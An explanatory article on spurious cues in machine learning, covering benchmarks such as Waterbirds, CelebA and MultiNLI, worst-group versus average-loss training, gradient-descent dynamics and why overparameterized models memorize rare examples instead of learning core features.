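# Spurious cues that rarely fail: average-loss training, worst-group training and rare episodes in reinforcement learning

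## What is a spurious cue that fails only occasionally?

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in most of a model's training data but is not what the task is about. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a standard example, Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures built to study this problem. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can score well in training by classifying the background. The bird itself is the core feature. It predicts the label against any background, though a blurred or half-hidden bird may still be hard to classify.

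The correlation is deliberate. Sagawa and colleagues cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a new scene, either ocean or lake for water, or bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set 95 percent of each kind of bird got the matching background and 5 percent got the wrong one. Label and background together divide the pictures into four groups, with sizes that *Mind the GAP* (2024), a later paper using the same benchmark, gives as follows:

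| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background points to the wrong label in 240 of the 4,795 pictures (5 percent). Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so only 56 of those 240 show a waterbird on land.

### Average loss and worst-group loss

A group is a subset of the training data that researchers define in advance, often by the combination of correct label *y* and cue value *a*. In the rare groups, the cue points to the wrong answer. Comparing models across groups requires a loss ℓ, a number that measures how bad a prediction is on one example. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error, so the mean loss is the error rate.

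Suppose a model has parameters θ, the training set has *n* examples, and group *g* has *n<sub>g</sub>* of them with mean loss *L<sub>g</sub>*(θ). The average loss is

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta).$$

Average-loss training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the θ that makes this as small as possible. Each group counts in proportion to its size. The worst-group loss drops the proportions and keeps only the largest term:

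$$R_{\max}(\theta)=\max_{g}\,L_g(\theta).$$

A model that classifies Waterbirds by background alone makes no errors in the two large groups and misclassifies every example in the two small ones, so its average loss is 240/4,795, or about 0.05, and its worst-group loss is 1. Real networks are less extreme. In the 2019 experiments, average-loss training gave 97.3 percent accuracy on average and 60.0 percent in the worst group.

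A model with low worst-group loss does well on future data that contain the same groups in any proportions, because its expected loss is a weighted average of the group losses and can't exceed the largest of them. This guarantee covers only the groups that somebody defined, and it holds only if low loss in training carries over to new examples.

That second condition often fails for an overparameterized model, which *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) defines as one larger than the size at which training error reaches zero. Once a model fits every training example, the loss of every group is close to zero, and so are the average and the maximum. Neither number can then distinguish a model that uses the bird from one that uses the background and has memorized the 240 exceptions, and the difference appears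 only on new pictures.

### Three standard datasets

Much of the research uses two other datasets alongside Waterbirds. In CelebA, the task is to classify celebrities' hair in photographs as blond or dark, and the cue is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The cue is a negation word in the hypothesis (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*), which crowdworkers tended to use when they wrote contradictions.

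| Dataset | Training examples | Cue | Smallest group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | background | 56 waterbirds on land | 1.17% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | gender | 1,387 blond men | 0.85% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | negation word | 1,521 entailments with a negation word | 0.74% |

The smallest group makes up roughly one example in a hundred in all three, but the cues differ in how often they fail. In Waterbirds, a land background usually means a landbird and a water background usually means a waterbird. The first rule fails for 1.6 percent of pictures with a land background, and the second for 15 percent of those with a water background. In CelebA, gender is a reliable cue only for men. *Mind the GAP* counts 66,874 dark-haired men and 1,387 blond ones, so predicting "not blond" for every man fails for 2 percent of them. It also counts 71,629 dark-haired women and 22,880 blond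 ones, so predicting "blond" for every woman would fail for three in four.

The spurious cue in MultiNLI, a negation word in the hypothesis, is usually absent. The counts for all six groups in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) imply that 14,671 hypotheses, or 7.1 percent, contain a negation word. Of those, 11,158 are contradictions. The rule "negation, therefore contradiction" fails in 24 percent of the cases where it applies, a higher rate than for either background in Waterbirds, but these failures make up only 1.7 percent of the dataset. The absence of a negation word carries little information, since 30 percent of pairs without one are contradictions, compared with a third overall.

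These shares vary between versions of a dataset. For example, *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) uses a two-class version of MultiNLI with 50,000 examples, in which the smallest group makes up 1.28 percent. Shares can also differ between training and test sets. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images themselves, so they were able to put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set, which gives 642 waterbirds on land for measuring accuracy. They weight the groups by their training shares when they report average accuracy. CelebA, by contrast, is a collection of existing photographs, and its test set has only 180 blond men.

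### Environments and the pooled failure rate

Training data often come from several sources or settings, such as hospitals, countries or types of task, and each is called an environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses pictures of cows as an example. In one environment, 80 percent of the cows stand in green pasture, and in another, photographed in a different country, 90 percent do. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but its strength differs, which is a sign that it may not hold elsewhere. The shape of the animal should identify a cow in either country.

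Environments and groups divide the data differently. The first environment contains cows on grass and cows off it, and each of those groups includes cows from both countries. The distinction matters because researchers commonly pool and shuffle their data before training. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling destroys the information about how a correlation varies between sources. It leaves the pooled failure rate, which is the fraction of all training examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer.

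To compute it, let environment *e* supply a share *w<sub>e</sub>* of the examples, and let the cue fail in a fraction *f<sub>e</sub>* of them. The pooled failure rate is

$$F=\sum_{e}w_e f_e.$$

If the cue fails only in some environments, which together supply a share *p* of the data, and fails there at rate *q*, all the other terms are zero and

$$F=p\,q.$$

The pooled failure rate is the share of examples that come from environments where the cue fails, multiplied by the failure rate within those environments. One large hospital can therefore count for more than several small ones.

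A model can fail often in some groups even when the product *F* is small. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a chest X-ray dataset in which many images of patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and its accuracy then drops on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. In a hypothetical training set from 50 hospitals of equal size, the drain matches the diagnosis every time in 49 of them. The fiftieth takes its X-rays before treatment, and half of its images show a collapsed lung with no drain. Then *p* is 0.02, *q* is 0.5 and *F* is 0.01. A model that detects only drains has an error rate of 1 percent over the pooled data, 50 percent in the fiftieth hospital, and 100 percent in the group of patients with a collapsed lung and no drain.

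A cue's pooled failure rate doesn't determine how often it fails in each environment. A pooled rate of 1 percent could come from a cue that fails for one patient in a hundred at every hospital, or from a cue that always fails at one hospital in a hundred. A model that uses only the cue has the same average loss in both cases, but its loss in the worst environment is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second.

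In Colored MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with added color, color is the spurious cue, and it fails at a different rate in each environment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a version with two training environments of equal size, where color disagrees with the label in 10 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second. The pooled failure rate is 15 percent. A quarter of the labels do not match the digit's shape, so in training shape, the core feature, is right 75 percent of the time and color 85 percent. In the test environment, color is wrong 90 percent of the time. A core feature keeps predicting the label when the environment changes, but it need not be the best predictor in the training data.

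Papers report the same quantity under several names. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) uses a "spurious ratio", the fraction of training examples in which cue and label agree, which equals 1 − *F*. A ratio of 0.90 means a pooled failure rate of 10 percent.

### Never, often and occasionally

How much the training data can correct a model depends on whether they contain any failures at all. Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. Lee and colleagues note that a classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds would then both be perfect on the data. Reweighting can't break this tie. Multiply the loss of each example *i* by any weight *v<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 0. The background classifier makes no errors, so with a loss of 1 per error

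$$\sum_i v_i\,\ell(\text{background};x_i,y_i)=0\;\le\;\sum_i v_i\,\ell(\text{animal};x_i,y_i).$$

If the training set has no cows on sand, no choice of weights gives the animal classifier a lower training loss than the background classifier. If the core feature is noisy, the animal classifier's loss is higher. Upweighting cows on sand has no effect because there are none, and the worst-group loss doesn't help either, because it is a maximum over only the groups that have members.

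A model trained on such data might still use the animal, perhaps because the animal is easier to learn, but nothing in the data favors it over the background. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that people decide what the task is, and somebody could just as well have wanted a classifier of backgrounds. They add that papers claiming to solve the problem from perfectly correlated data alone usually rely on some hidden extra information. Very little extra information may be enough. In the cow example, the label of one picture of a cow in the desert determines which classifier is right.

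At the other extreme, the cue fails often. If two labels are equally common and the cue is wrong half the time in each class, it carries no information about the label, and a model that relies on it incurs loss throughout training. The loss therefore favors the core feature, but the model may still fail to learn it. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to tell whether the sum of a sequence of integers is odd or even, with the parity of the largest number as the cue. They then tested the networks on sequences where the cue was anti-correlated with the answer. A two-layer network reached perfect accuracy in 77 percent of training runs when the cue had agreed with the label 90 percent of the time, and in none when it had agreed half the time. One-layer networks did not benefit from this imbalance, which kept them relying on the cue.

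A cue that fails only occasionally lies between these extremes, failing in a few environments or in a small fraction of one. There is no sharp line between occasional and frequent failure, but occasional failure differs in kind from no failure because the data contain examples where the cue fails. Weighting the groups or taking the maximum of their losses can therefore make a difference. But these examples have little effect on the average loss. A model that uses only the cue has an average loss of *F*, which is 0.05 in Waterbirds and 0.01 in the hospital example.

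Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has the same structure, with levels or episodes in place of examples. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse in mazes where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. Going to the corner earns nearly the same reward as going to the cheese, except in a small share of levels. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the group definitions to language-model agents. Their cue is a piece of text that accompanied all 500 factual questions in training and none of the 500 mathematical ones.

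## Why does training on average loss keep a cue that usually works?

Average-loss training can keep a cue for two separate reasons. First, if the cue lowers the average loss, the best possible predictor for the training mixture relies on it, however much data there is. Second, gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, puts weight on the cue early in training and takes a very long time to make that weight unimportant. This happens even when the core feature predicts perfectly and the cue adds nothing.

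### When the cue lowers average loss

Suppose two labels, +1 and −1, are equally common. A cue matches the label in 95 percent of cases and the core feature matches it in 90 percent, perhaps because some of the photographs are blurred. Given the label, the two features err independently of each other, which produces four kinds of case:

| | Core feature right | Core feature wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cue right | 85.5% | 9.5% |
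| Cue wrong | 4.5% | 0.5% |

The cue and the core feature disagree in 14 percent of cases, and the cue is right in about two thirds of those. A predictor that follows the cue whenever they disagree is therefore wrong in 5 percent of all cases, while one that follows the core feature is wrong in 10 percent.

Log-odds express the same thing as weights. Write the cue as *a* and the core feature as *c*, each +1 or −1 according to the label it points to. By Bayes' rule,

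$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid a,c)}{P(y=-1\mid a,c)}=a\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}+c\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}=2.94\,a+2.20\,c.$$

The cue's weight is ln 19 ≈ 2.94 and the core feature's is ln 9 ≈ 2.20, so the sum always has the sign of the cue, *a*. The core feature changes only the predictor's confidence, which is 99 percent when the features agree and 68 percent when they don't.

The predictor with the lowest average error makes all its errors in the rare group, where the cue fails. It is wrong in every one of those cases, although the core feature is right in nine out of ten of them. A predictor that used only the core feature would err in 10 percent of cases, both in the rare group and elsewhere. Its worst-group error would be a tenth as large, but its average error would be twice as large, so training on average loss favors the cue. More data from the same mixture would not change this, because it would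 only give more precise estimates of the cue's 95 percent accuracy and the core feature's 90 percent.

Giving the rare group more weight in the training loss reduces the model's reliance on the cue. If the group carries a share *w* of the total weight, the cue's log-odds weight is ln((1 − *w*)/*w*), which falls below the core feature's ln 9 once *w* exceeds 10 percent. Every decision then follows the core feature. If the share starts at 5 percent, multiplying the loss on each rare example by 19/9, or about 2.1, raises it to 10 percent. The cue still affects the model's confidence until the rare group carries half the total weight, when the cue's weight reaches zero.

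The same comparison applies to any two-valued cue and core feature that err independently given the label, so the best average predictor follows the cue if it errs less often than the core feature. In the version of Colored MNIST described earlier, color is wrong less often than shape in the training data, so a model that minimizes average loss should follow color. Most core features are graded, giving strong evidence in a sharp photograph and weak evidence in a blurred one. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a graded case in which the cue and core feature are both noisy measurements of the label. The best classifier combines them, and the cue can change the prediction when the core measurement is ambiguous. As the noise in the core feature goes to zero, the best classifier stops using the cue.

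A cue can lower the loss on new data even when the label depends only on the core feature. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyze linear regression on inputs with two parts, such as a boat and the blue background behind it. The label is a linear function of the core feature, here the boat, plus noise. To measure how much a model relies on the background, they combine it with an unrelated foreground, such as a truck, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label, which is zero if the model ignores the background.

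With far more examples than input dimensions and no further constraint, reliance on the background is close to zero. But adding a ridge penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, often helps because it limits how closely the model fits noise. The penalty is also smaller when weight is spread over correlated inputs. A weight of 1 on one input adds λ to the loss, while weights of ½ on two nearly identical inputs add a total of λ/2. The penalty therefore shifts some weight from the boat to the background.

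Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and with core inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the λ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rising with λ. So anyone who tunes λ on held-out data from the same mixture will choose a model that uses the background. In their experiments on photographs of boats and trucks, simpler backgrounds led to more reliance and a lower test loss. If foreground and background become independent, reliance on the background becomes harmful, and a lower bound on the loss grows with reliance.

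Removing the ridge penalty doesn't stop large models from relying on the cue. Bombari and Mondelli also study a network with a fixed random first layer and many more parameters than examples. They show that even when the network is trained with no penalty, it makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a positive ridge penalty. Their theorem doesn't cover networks that train all their layers, but a fully trained two-layer network in their experiments also relied on the cue with almost no penalty.

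### A perfect core feature and slow convergence

When the core feature predicts the label perfectly, a model has no statistical reason to use the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues asked why models still rely on cues in such tasks, and reduced the question to a dataset with four distinct points. Let *p* now be the share of training examples in which cue and label agree, so the pooled failure rate is *F* = 1 − *p*. The core feature always equals the label *y*, which is +1 or −1. The cue equals *yB* in a share *p* of the examples and −*yB* in the rest, where *B* is its strength. A linear classifier multiplies the features by weights *w*<sub>core</sub> and *w*<sub>cue</sub> and predicts the sign of the sum.

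The classifier that separates these points by the widest margin gives the cue no weight. On separable data such as these, gradient descent approaches the widest-margin classifier if it runs forever. It starts in another direction, though. When both weights are zero, every example has the same loss and the same influence, so the first step moves the weights along the average of *y* times the features. For the core feature that average is 1. For the cue it is

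$$pB-(1-p)B=(2p-1)B.$$

The cue gets nine tenths of the push that the core feature gets when *B* = 1 and *p* = 0.95, and none when *p* = 0.5. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect of unequal group sizes statistical skew. They distinguish it from geometric skew, which arises because larger groups are harder to fit and persists even in the maximum-margin classifier.

Later steps could correct the first one, but they become smaller and smaller. Under the exponential loss, exp(−*y* × score), an example that the model classifies with confidence has almost no loss and almost no gradient. For *B* = 1 the equations have an exact solution:

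$$w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{cue}}=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{cue}}=\ln\bigl(1+2(1-p)t\bigr).$$

Here *t* is training time, roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The cue's weight never falls. It climbs toward ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 1.47 for *p* = 0.95, and stays there. It loses importance only because the core feature's weight keeps growing, at about the pace of ln *t*. The solution gives these values for the ratio of the cue's weight to the core feature's:

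| Cue agrees with label | *t* = 1 | *t* = 100 | *t* = 10,000 | *t* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Once the cue's weight has leveled off, halving the ratio requires doubling ln *t*, which means squaring the training time *t*. At a learning rate of 0.001, *t* = 100 is already 100,000 steps.

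Theorem 2 of Nagarajan and colleagues extends the result to core features with many dimensions. It assumes that the core features predict the label perfectly, that the cue takes two values and is independent of the core features given the label, and that the core features have the same distribution in the common and the rare groups. Then

$$\frac{k_1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{pF}}\;\le\;r(t)\;\le\;\frac{k_2}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{p}{F}$$

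once *t* is large. Here *r*(*t*) is the cue's contribution to the score divided by the size of the core features' contribution, *F* is again 1 − *p*, and *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> are positive constants. Both bounds are zero at *p* = 0.5 and increase with *p*. They establish the rate of decay, 1/ln *t*, more firmly than the amount of reliance. At *p* = 0.95 the two logarithms that depend on *p* are 0.47 and 2.94, so the bounds would be a factor of six apart even if the constants were equal.

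This reliance does not always cause errors. In the four-point task with *B* = 1, the core feature's weight exceeds the cue's from the first step, and the classifier gets every training example right, including the rare ones. The classifier fails if the core signal later becomes weaker or the cue stronger. At *t* = 100 and *p* = 0.95, a misleading cue reverses the decision if it is 2.7 times as strong as in training.

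Stronger cues also do harm during training. The first step changes a rare example's margin (*y* times its score) in proportion to 1 − (2*p* − 1)*B*², which is negative for *p* = 0.95 once *B* exceeds 1.05. When it is negative, the rare group's loss rises at first while the average loss falls. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the same pattern for the logistic loss, which starts at ln 2 for every example. Early in training, the loss drops below ln 2 for the common group and, if the cue is strong enough, rises above ln 2 for the rare group.

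To test statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took 30,000 images of handwritten digits, to be classified as 0–4 or 5–9, and made two copies of each. In one copy a cue, an extra image channel that was either all on or all off, matched the label, and in the other it contradicted the label. Across these 60,000 images, the cue and the label are uncorrelated. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one, for a total of 330,000 images. Duplication leaves the geometry of the data unchanged, so any difference between networks trained on the two sets must come from how often each kind of copy appears.

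The network trained on the 10:1 data was less robust when the researchers reversed the correlation and varied the strength of the cue. They found the same in a larger image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a colored line as the cue. There, even the network trained on balanced data was somewhat sensitive to the line, which suggests that frequency is not the only cause.

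### Strong and simple cues delay the core feature

A linear classifier is given its features, but a neural network has to learn them, and some take longer than others. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured how much a cue delays this learning. They trained networks on strings of +1s and −1s, where they could set the difficulty of each feature exactly. In one task, the core feature is the product of the values at ten positions in the string, and the cue is the product of the values at four others. Products of more positions, called higher-degree parities, are harder to learn. The network had two layers and 100 hidden units, and it received new examples throughout training, so it could not succeed by memorizing.

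The network took longer to learn the core feature when the cue was simpler or more reliable. Even a cue almost as complex as the core feature delayed learning substantially. Reliability made little difference until the cue agreed with the label about 80 percent of the time. Above that, training time rose sharply.

Part of the explanation is a short calculation. Suppose one part of the network has already learned the best predictor that uses only the cue. That predictor gives probability *p* to the label the cue points to, so its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), or 2.94 for a cue that is right 95 percent of the time. Under the logistic loss, the pull of each example on the rest of the network is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Examples in which the cue is right make up a share *p* of the data and each pull with strength 1 − *p*. Those in which it is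 wrong make up 1 − *p* of the data and pull with strength *p*. The total pull toward the core feature is 2*p*(1 − *p*), compared with ½ when there is no correlation, and the ratio of the two is

$$4p(1-p).$$

| Cue agrees with label | Remaining gradient toward the core feature |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |

A cue that fails in 1 percent of examples cuts the gradient toward the core feature by a factor of 25. The cue already accounts for the common examples, so they contribute little to this gradient, and the examples where it fails are too few to add much. The network learns a simpler cue sooner, so its learning of the core feature slows down earlier.

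A feature's simplicity strongly affects how early a network learns it. In the parity tasks of Qiu and colleagues, the initial gradient toward a feature shrinks by a factor of roughly *n*, the length of the string, for every two positions that the feature adds. Reliability only multiplies the gradient by 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that the cue agrees with the label. A cue that agrees 75 percent of the time therefore has half the initial gradient of a fully reliable one, while needing two more positions in a string of length 20 reduces a core feature's gradient by about 95 percent. The order is less clear in other tasks. When the cue and the core feature were both built up in stages, from short products to longer ones, the network learned them at the same time.

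A reliable cue doesn't always hinder learning of the core feature. It helped the two-layer transformers of Chou and Hoang described earlier, perhaps because learning the parity of one number is a useful step towards learning the parity of the sum. Qiu and colleagues put the cue and the core feature in separate positions, which rules out such help.

Qiu and colleagues assume in their calculation that part of the network has already learned the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) drop that assumption in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* and follow a two-layer network from its random starting weights. The label depends on whether two of the *d* inputs differ, a function known as exclusive or (XOR), and the cue is a single third input. They prove that the network learns the cue first. If the rare group is small enough, the cue still dominates after about as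 many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without a cue. At that point, accuracy approaches 100 percent in the common group and zero in the rare group as *d* grows.

Both features initially grow exponentially at similar rates, but the cue has a head start that grows with the square root of *d*, the number of inputs. Once the cue gives the common examples a wide margin, their gradients nearly vanish and the core feature's growth stalls. The theorem requires the rare group's share to shrink faster than 1/ln *d* as *d* grows, so it describes extremely rare failures. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only simulations and a simplified model.

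### When average-loss training drops the cue

In the two-valued example, the predictor with the lowest average loss follows the core feature over the cue only if the core feature is wrong less often than the cue. It still gives the cue some weight unless the cue carries no information about the label beyond what the core feature provides, as when the core feature is perfect.

To learn the core feature, a network also needs enough examples where the cue fails and enough training time. With an unlimited supply of new examples, Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned it perfectly, even when the cue failed only 1 percent of the time. Many runs limited to a fixed set of 20,000 strings never learned it well. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100 inputs, the network likewise learned XOR if the rare group was large enough, and eventually classified both groups perfectly.

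Their simplified model, which follows one hidden unit, gives an estimate of the wait. Starting from a fully learned cue and a core weight of size *s*, the core feature overtakes the cue at time

$$\tau^{*}=\frac{\ln\left(\sqrt{\gamma}/s\right)}{2F(1-F)\,\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\ln\frac{1-F}{F}.$$

The denominator contains the product *F*(1 − *F*), which also slows learning in the calculation by Qiu and colleagues. For *s* = 0.01, the formula gives 18 units of training time if the cue fails in 5 percent of examples, 59 if it fails in 1 percent and 404 if it fails in 0.1 percent. The absolute numbers mean little for a real network, but the trend is informative. Making failures ten times rarer, from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, multiplies the training time by nearly seven.

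The amount of data matters for a related reason. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus a list of corrections. A simple cue gives a short rule but a long list. The list grows with the dataset, until a more complex rule with fewer corrections gives a shorter description overall. Suppose a perfect core feature takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the cue. By standard information theory, a cue that fails in 5 percent of examples needs about 0.29 bits of corrections per label, and one that fails in 1 percent needs about 0.08. The core feature therefore gives the shorter description after about 3,500 examples if the cue fails in 5 percent of them, and after about 12,400 if it fails in 1 percent.

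On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks switched features in the order this theory predicts. Kasetty and colleagues point out that more data can also do harm. If the unreliable cue is the more complex feature, a small dataset may keep a model from learning it.

A penalty on large weights can make a model rely on the cue less or more, depending on which solution the model would reach without the penalty. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, because it greatly speeds up convergence to the widest-margin classifier. In their four-point task, that classifier ignores the cue. In Bombari and Mondelli's regression, the unpenalized solution already ignores the cue when data are plentiful, and a moderate penalty moves the model away from that solution.

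Pretraining can make the core feature available from the start. Qiu and colleagues found that image networks pretrained on a large general collection of photographs were much less sensitive to a cue's reliability and simplicity than networks trained from random weights. On Waterbirds, the networks trained from random weights didn't learn the core feature at all.

Even a network that has learned to decide by the core feature usually retains the cue. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, separate groups of hidden units came to represent the two features. When the cue agreed with the label about 60 percent of the time, the weights on its units shrank as the core feature developed, but when it agreed much more often, they persisted through long training, even with weight decay. The core feature outweighed the cue but didn't replace it, so the cue still raised the network's confidence in the correct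 label when it agreed with that label and lowered it when it didn't.

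## Why can a model fit every training example and still fail when the cue fails?

A model with zero training error also classifies the rare group's training examples correctly. On Waterbirds, it gives the right label to all 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, yet it may misclassify more than 40 percent of new pictures of the same kind. It has memorized the 56 by relying on details that don't carry over to other pictures, such as the pattern of branches in one photograph. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, point out that once memorization has brought the training loss to zero, training no longer pushes the model to learn the core feature.

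### Model size and worst-group error

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues measured how worst-group error changes as models grow. They trained with upweighting, dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data so all groups counted equally. For CelebA they used a ten-layer image network and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they passed each picture through a fixed pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of the resulting features, and fitted a logistic regression to those.

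| Worst-group error | Best small model, training | Best small model, test | Models with zero training error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The best small model on CelebA was the smallest of all, with width 1, and the best on Waterbirds had 90 random features. Average test error, by contrast, fell as model size increased on both datasets.

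The pattern depends on upweighting. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the same models on average loss, worst-group error was above 50 percent on CelebA and around 44 percent on Waterbirds at every model size. On Waterbirds, then, large models lost most of the benefit that upweighting gave to small ones, but they did no worse than under average-loss training. A small model can't fit every training example, and heavy weights on the rare group make errors there add more to the loss, which pushes the model toward the core feature. A large model can rely on the background and still fit the rare examples one by one.

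The small models also show that the data contain a pattern that works in every group. A large model could learn that pattern and memorize only the examples that the pattern gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it fails to do this because training favors solutions that require less memorization.

### The cost of memorizing an example

They make this idea exact with a linear classifier. The label *y* and the cue value *a* are each +1 or −1. They agree in *n*<sub>maj</sub> common examples and disagree in *n*<sub>min</sub> rare ones, for a total of *n*. Each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and *N* noise features:

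$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{cue}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma_{\text{cue}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N}I_N\right).$$

The noise features carry no information about the label, but together they act as a fingerprint for each example. When *N* is much larger than *n*, the fingerprints of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so putting weight along one fingerprint changes that example's score and almost no others.

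A separator is a weight vector *w* that gives every training example a margin *y*(*w*·*x*) of at least 1. With enough noise features, there are many separators. The one with the smallest norm ‖*w*‖ is, up to scale, the widest-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches with or without upweighting. The model therefore relies on whichever feature allows a separator with a smaller norm.

Memorization adds to the norm. Suppose the core and spurious features leave an example short of the required margin by an amount *m*. The noise weights have to make up the difference. A fingerprint has squared length of about σ<sub>noise</sub>², so this takes a coefficient of *m*/σ<sub>noise</sub>² along it and adds

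$$\left(\frac{m}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\right)^{2}\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2=\frac{m^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

to ‖*w*‖².

If a cue without noise has a weight of 1, every common example reaches a margin of 1 with no memorization. Each rare example has a margin of −1, which is 2 too low, and making up the difference by memorization adds 4/σ<sub>noise</sub>² to the squared norm. The total squared norm is 1 + 4*n*<sub>min</sub>/σ<sub>noise</sub>².

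If the model instead uses only the core feature, with σ<sub>core</sub> = 1, that feature points to the wrong label in 16 percent of both common and rare examples. A larger weight on it pushes the predictions for those examples further in the wrong direction. In some other examples, the feature points to the right label but too weakly. At the best choice of weight, using the noise features to fit these examples adds about 0.46/σ<sub>noise</sub>² to the squared norm of the weights per example, averaged over the whole dataset.

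With 1,000 examples, 50 of them rare, and σ<sub>noise</sub>² = 1, the cue-based separator has a squared norm of 201, even though it has to memorize the entire rare group. The core-based separator has a squared norm of about 460. The cue-based separator's norm would stay smaller until the rare group reached about 115 examples.

Two propositions give the general form. Under the noise conditions of the theorem below and with enough noise features, Proposition 1 states that, with high probability, some separator that ignores the core feature satisfies

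$$\lVert w\rVert^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

Proposition 2 states that every separator that ignores the cue satisfies

$$\lVert w\rVert^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

The γs are positive constants. The classifier's norm grows with the size of the rare group if it relies on the cue, and with the size of the whole dataset if it relies on the core feature. If the rare group is a small enough part of the data, the classifier with the smallest norm uses the cue.

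Most separators use a mixture of both features, and Theorem 1 covers those as well. It assumes that:

- the common groups make up at least 1 − 1/2001 of the data, and there are at least 100 rare examples;
- the core feature is noisy, with σ<sub>core</sub>² ≥ 1;
- the cue is precise, with σ<sub>cue</sub>² ≤ 1/(16 ln(100 *n*<sub>maj</sub>));
- the noise features are not too large, with σ<sub>noise</sub>² ≤ *n*<sub>maj</sub>/600², since otherwise memorization would be cheap.

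Then, once *N* is large enough, the widest-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. The theorem also covers a classifier with no noise features, trained with upweighting on unlimited data. Its worst-group error is below 1/4 when the rare group makes up exactly 1/2001 of the data, σ<sub>core</sub>² = 1 and the cue is noiseless.

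These conditions are demanding. The first requires a dataset of at least 200,100 examples, and at that size the third limits the cue's standard deviation to about 0.06. But the conditions are only sufficient, and simulations show the same effect when failures are far more common.

### Varying the rare group and the cue

Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 examples with 100 core inputs and 100 spurious inputs each, and made a tenth of the examples rare. Averaging the core inputs estimates the label with a standard deviation of 1, while averaging the spurious inputs estimates the cue value ten times as precisely. They fitted upweighted logistic regressions on random combinations of these inputs. A small model had the lowest worst-group test error, 28.5 percent, and the error leveled off at around 55 percent for very large models.

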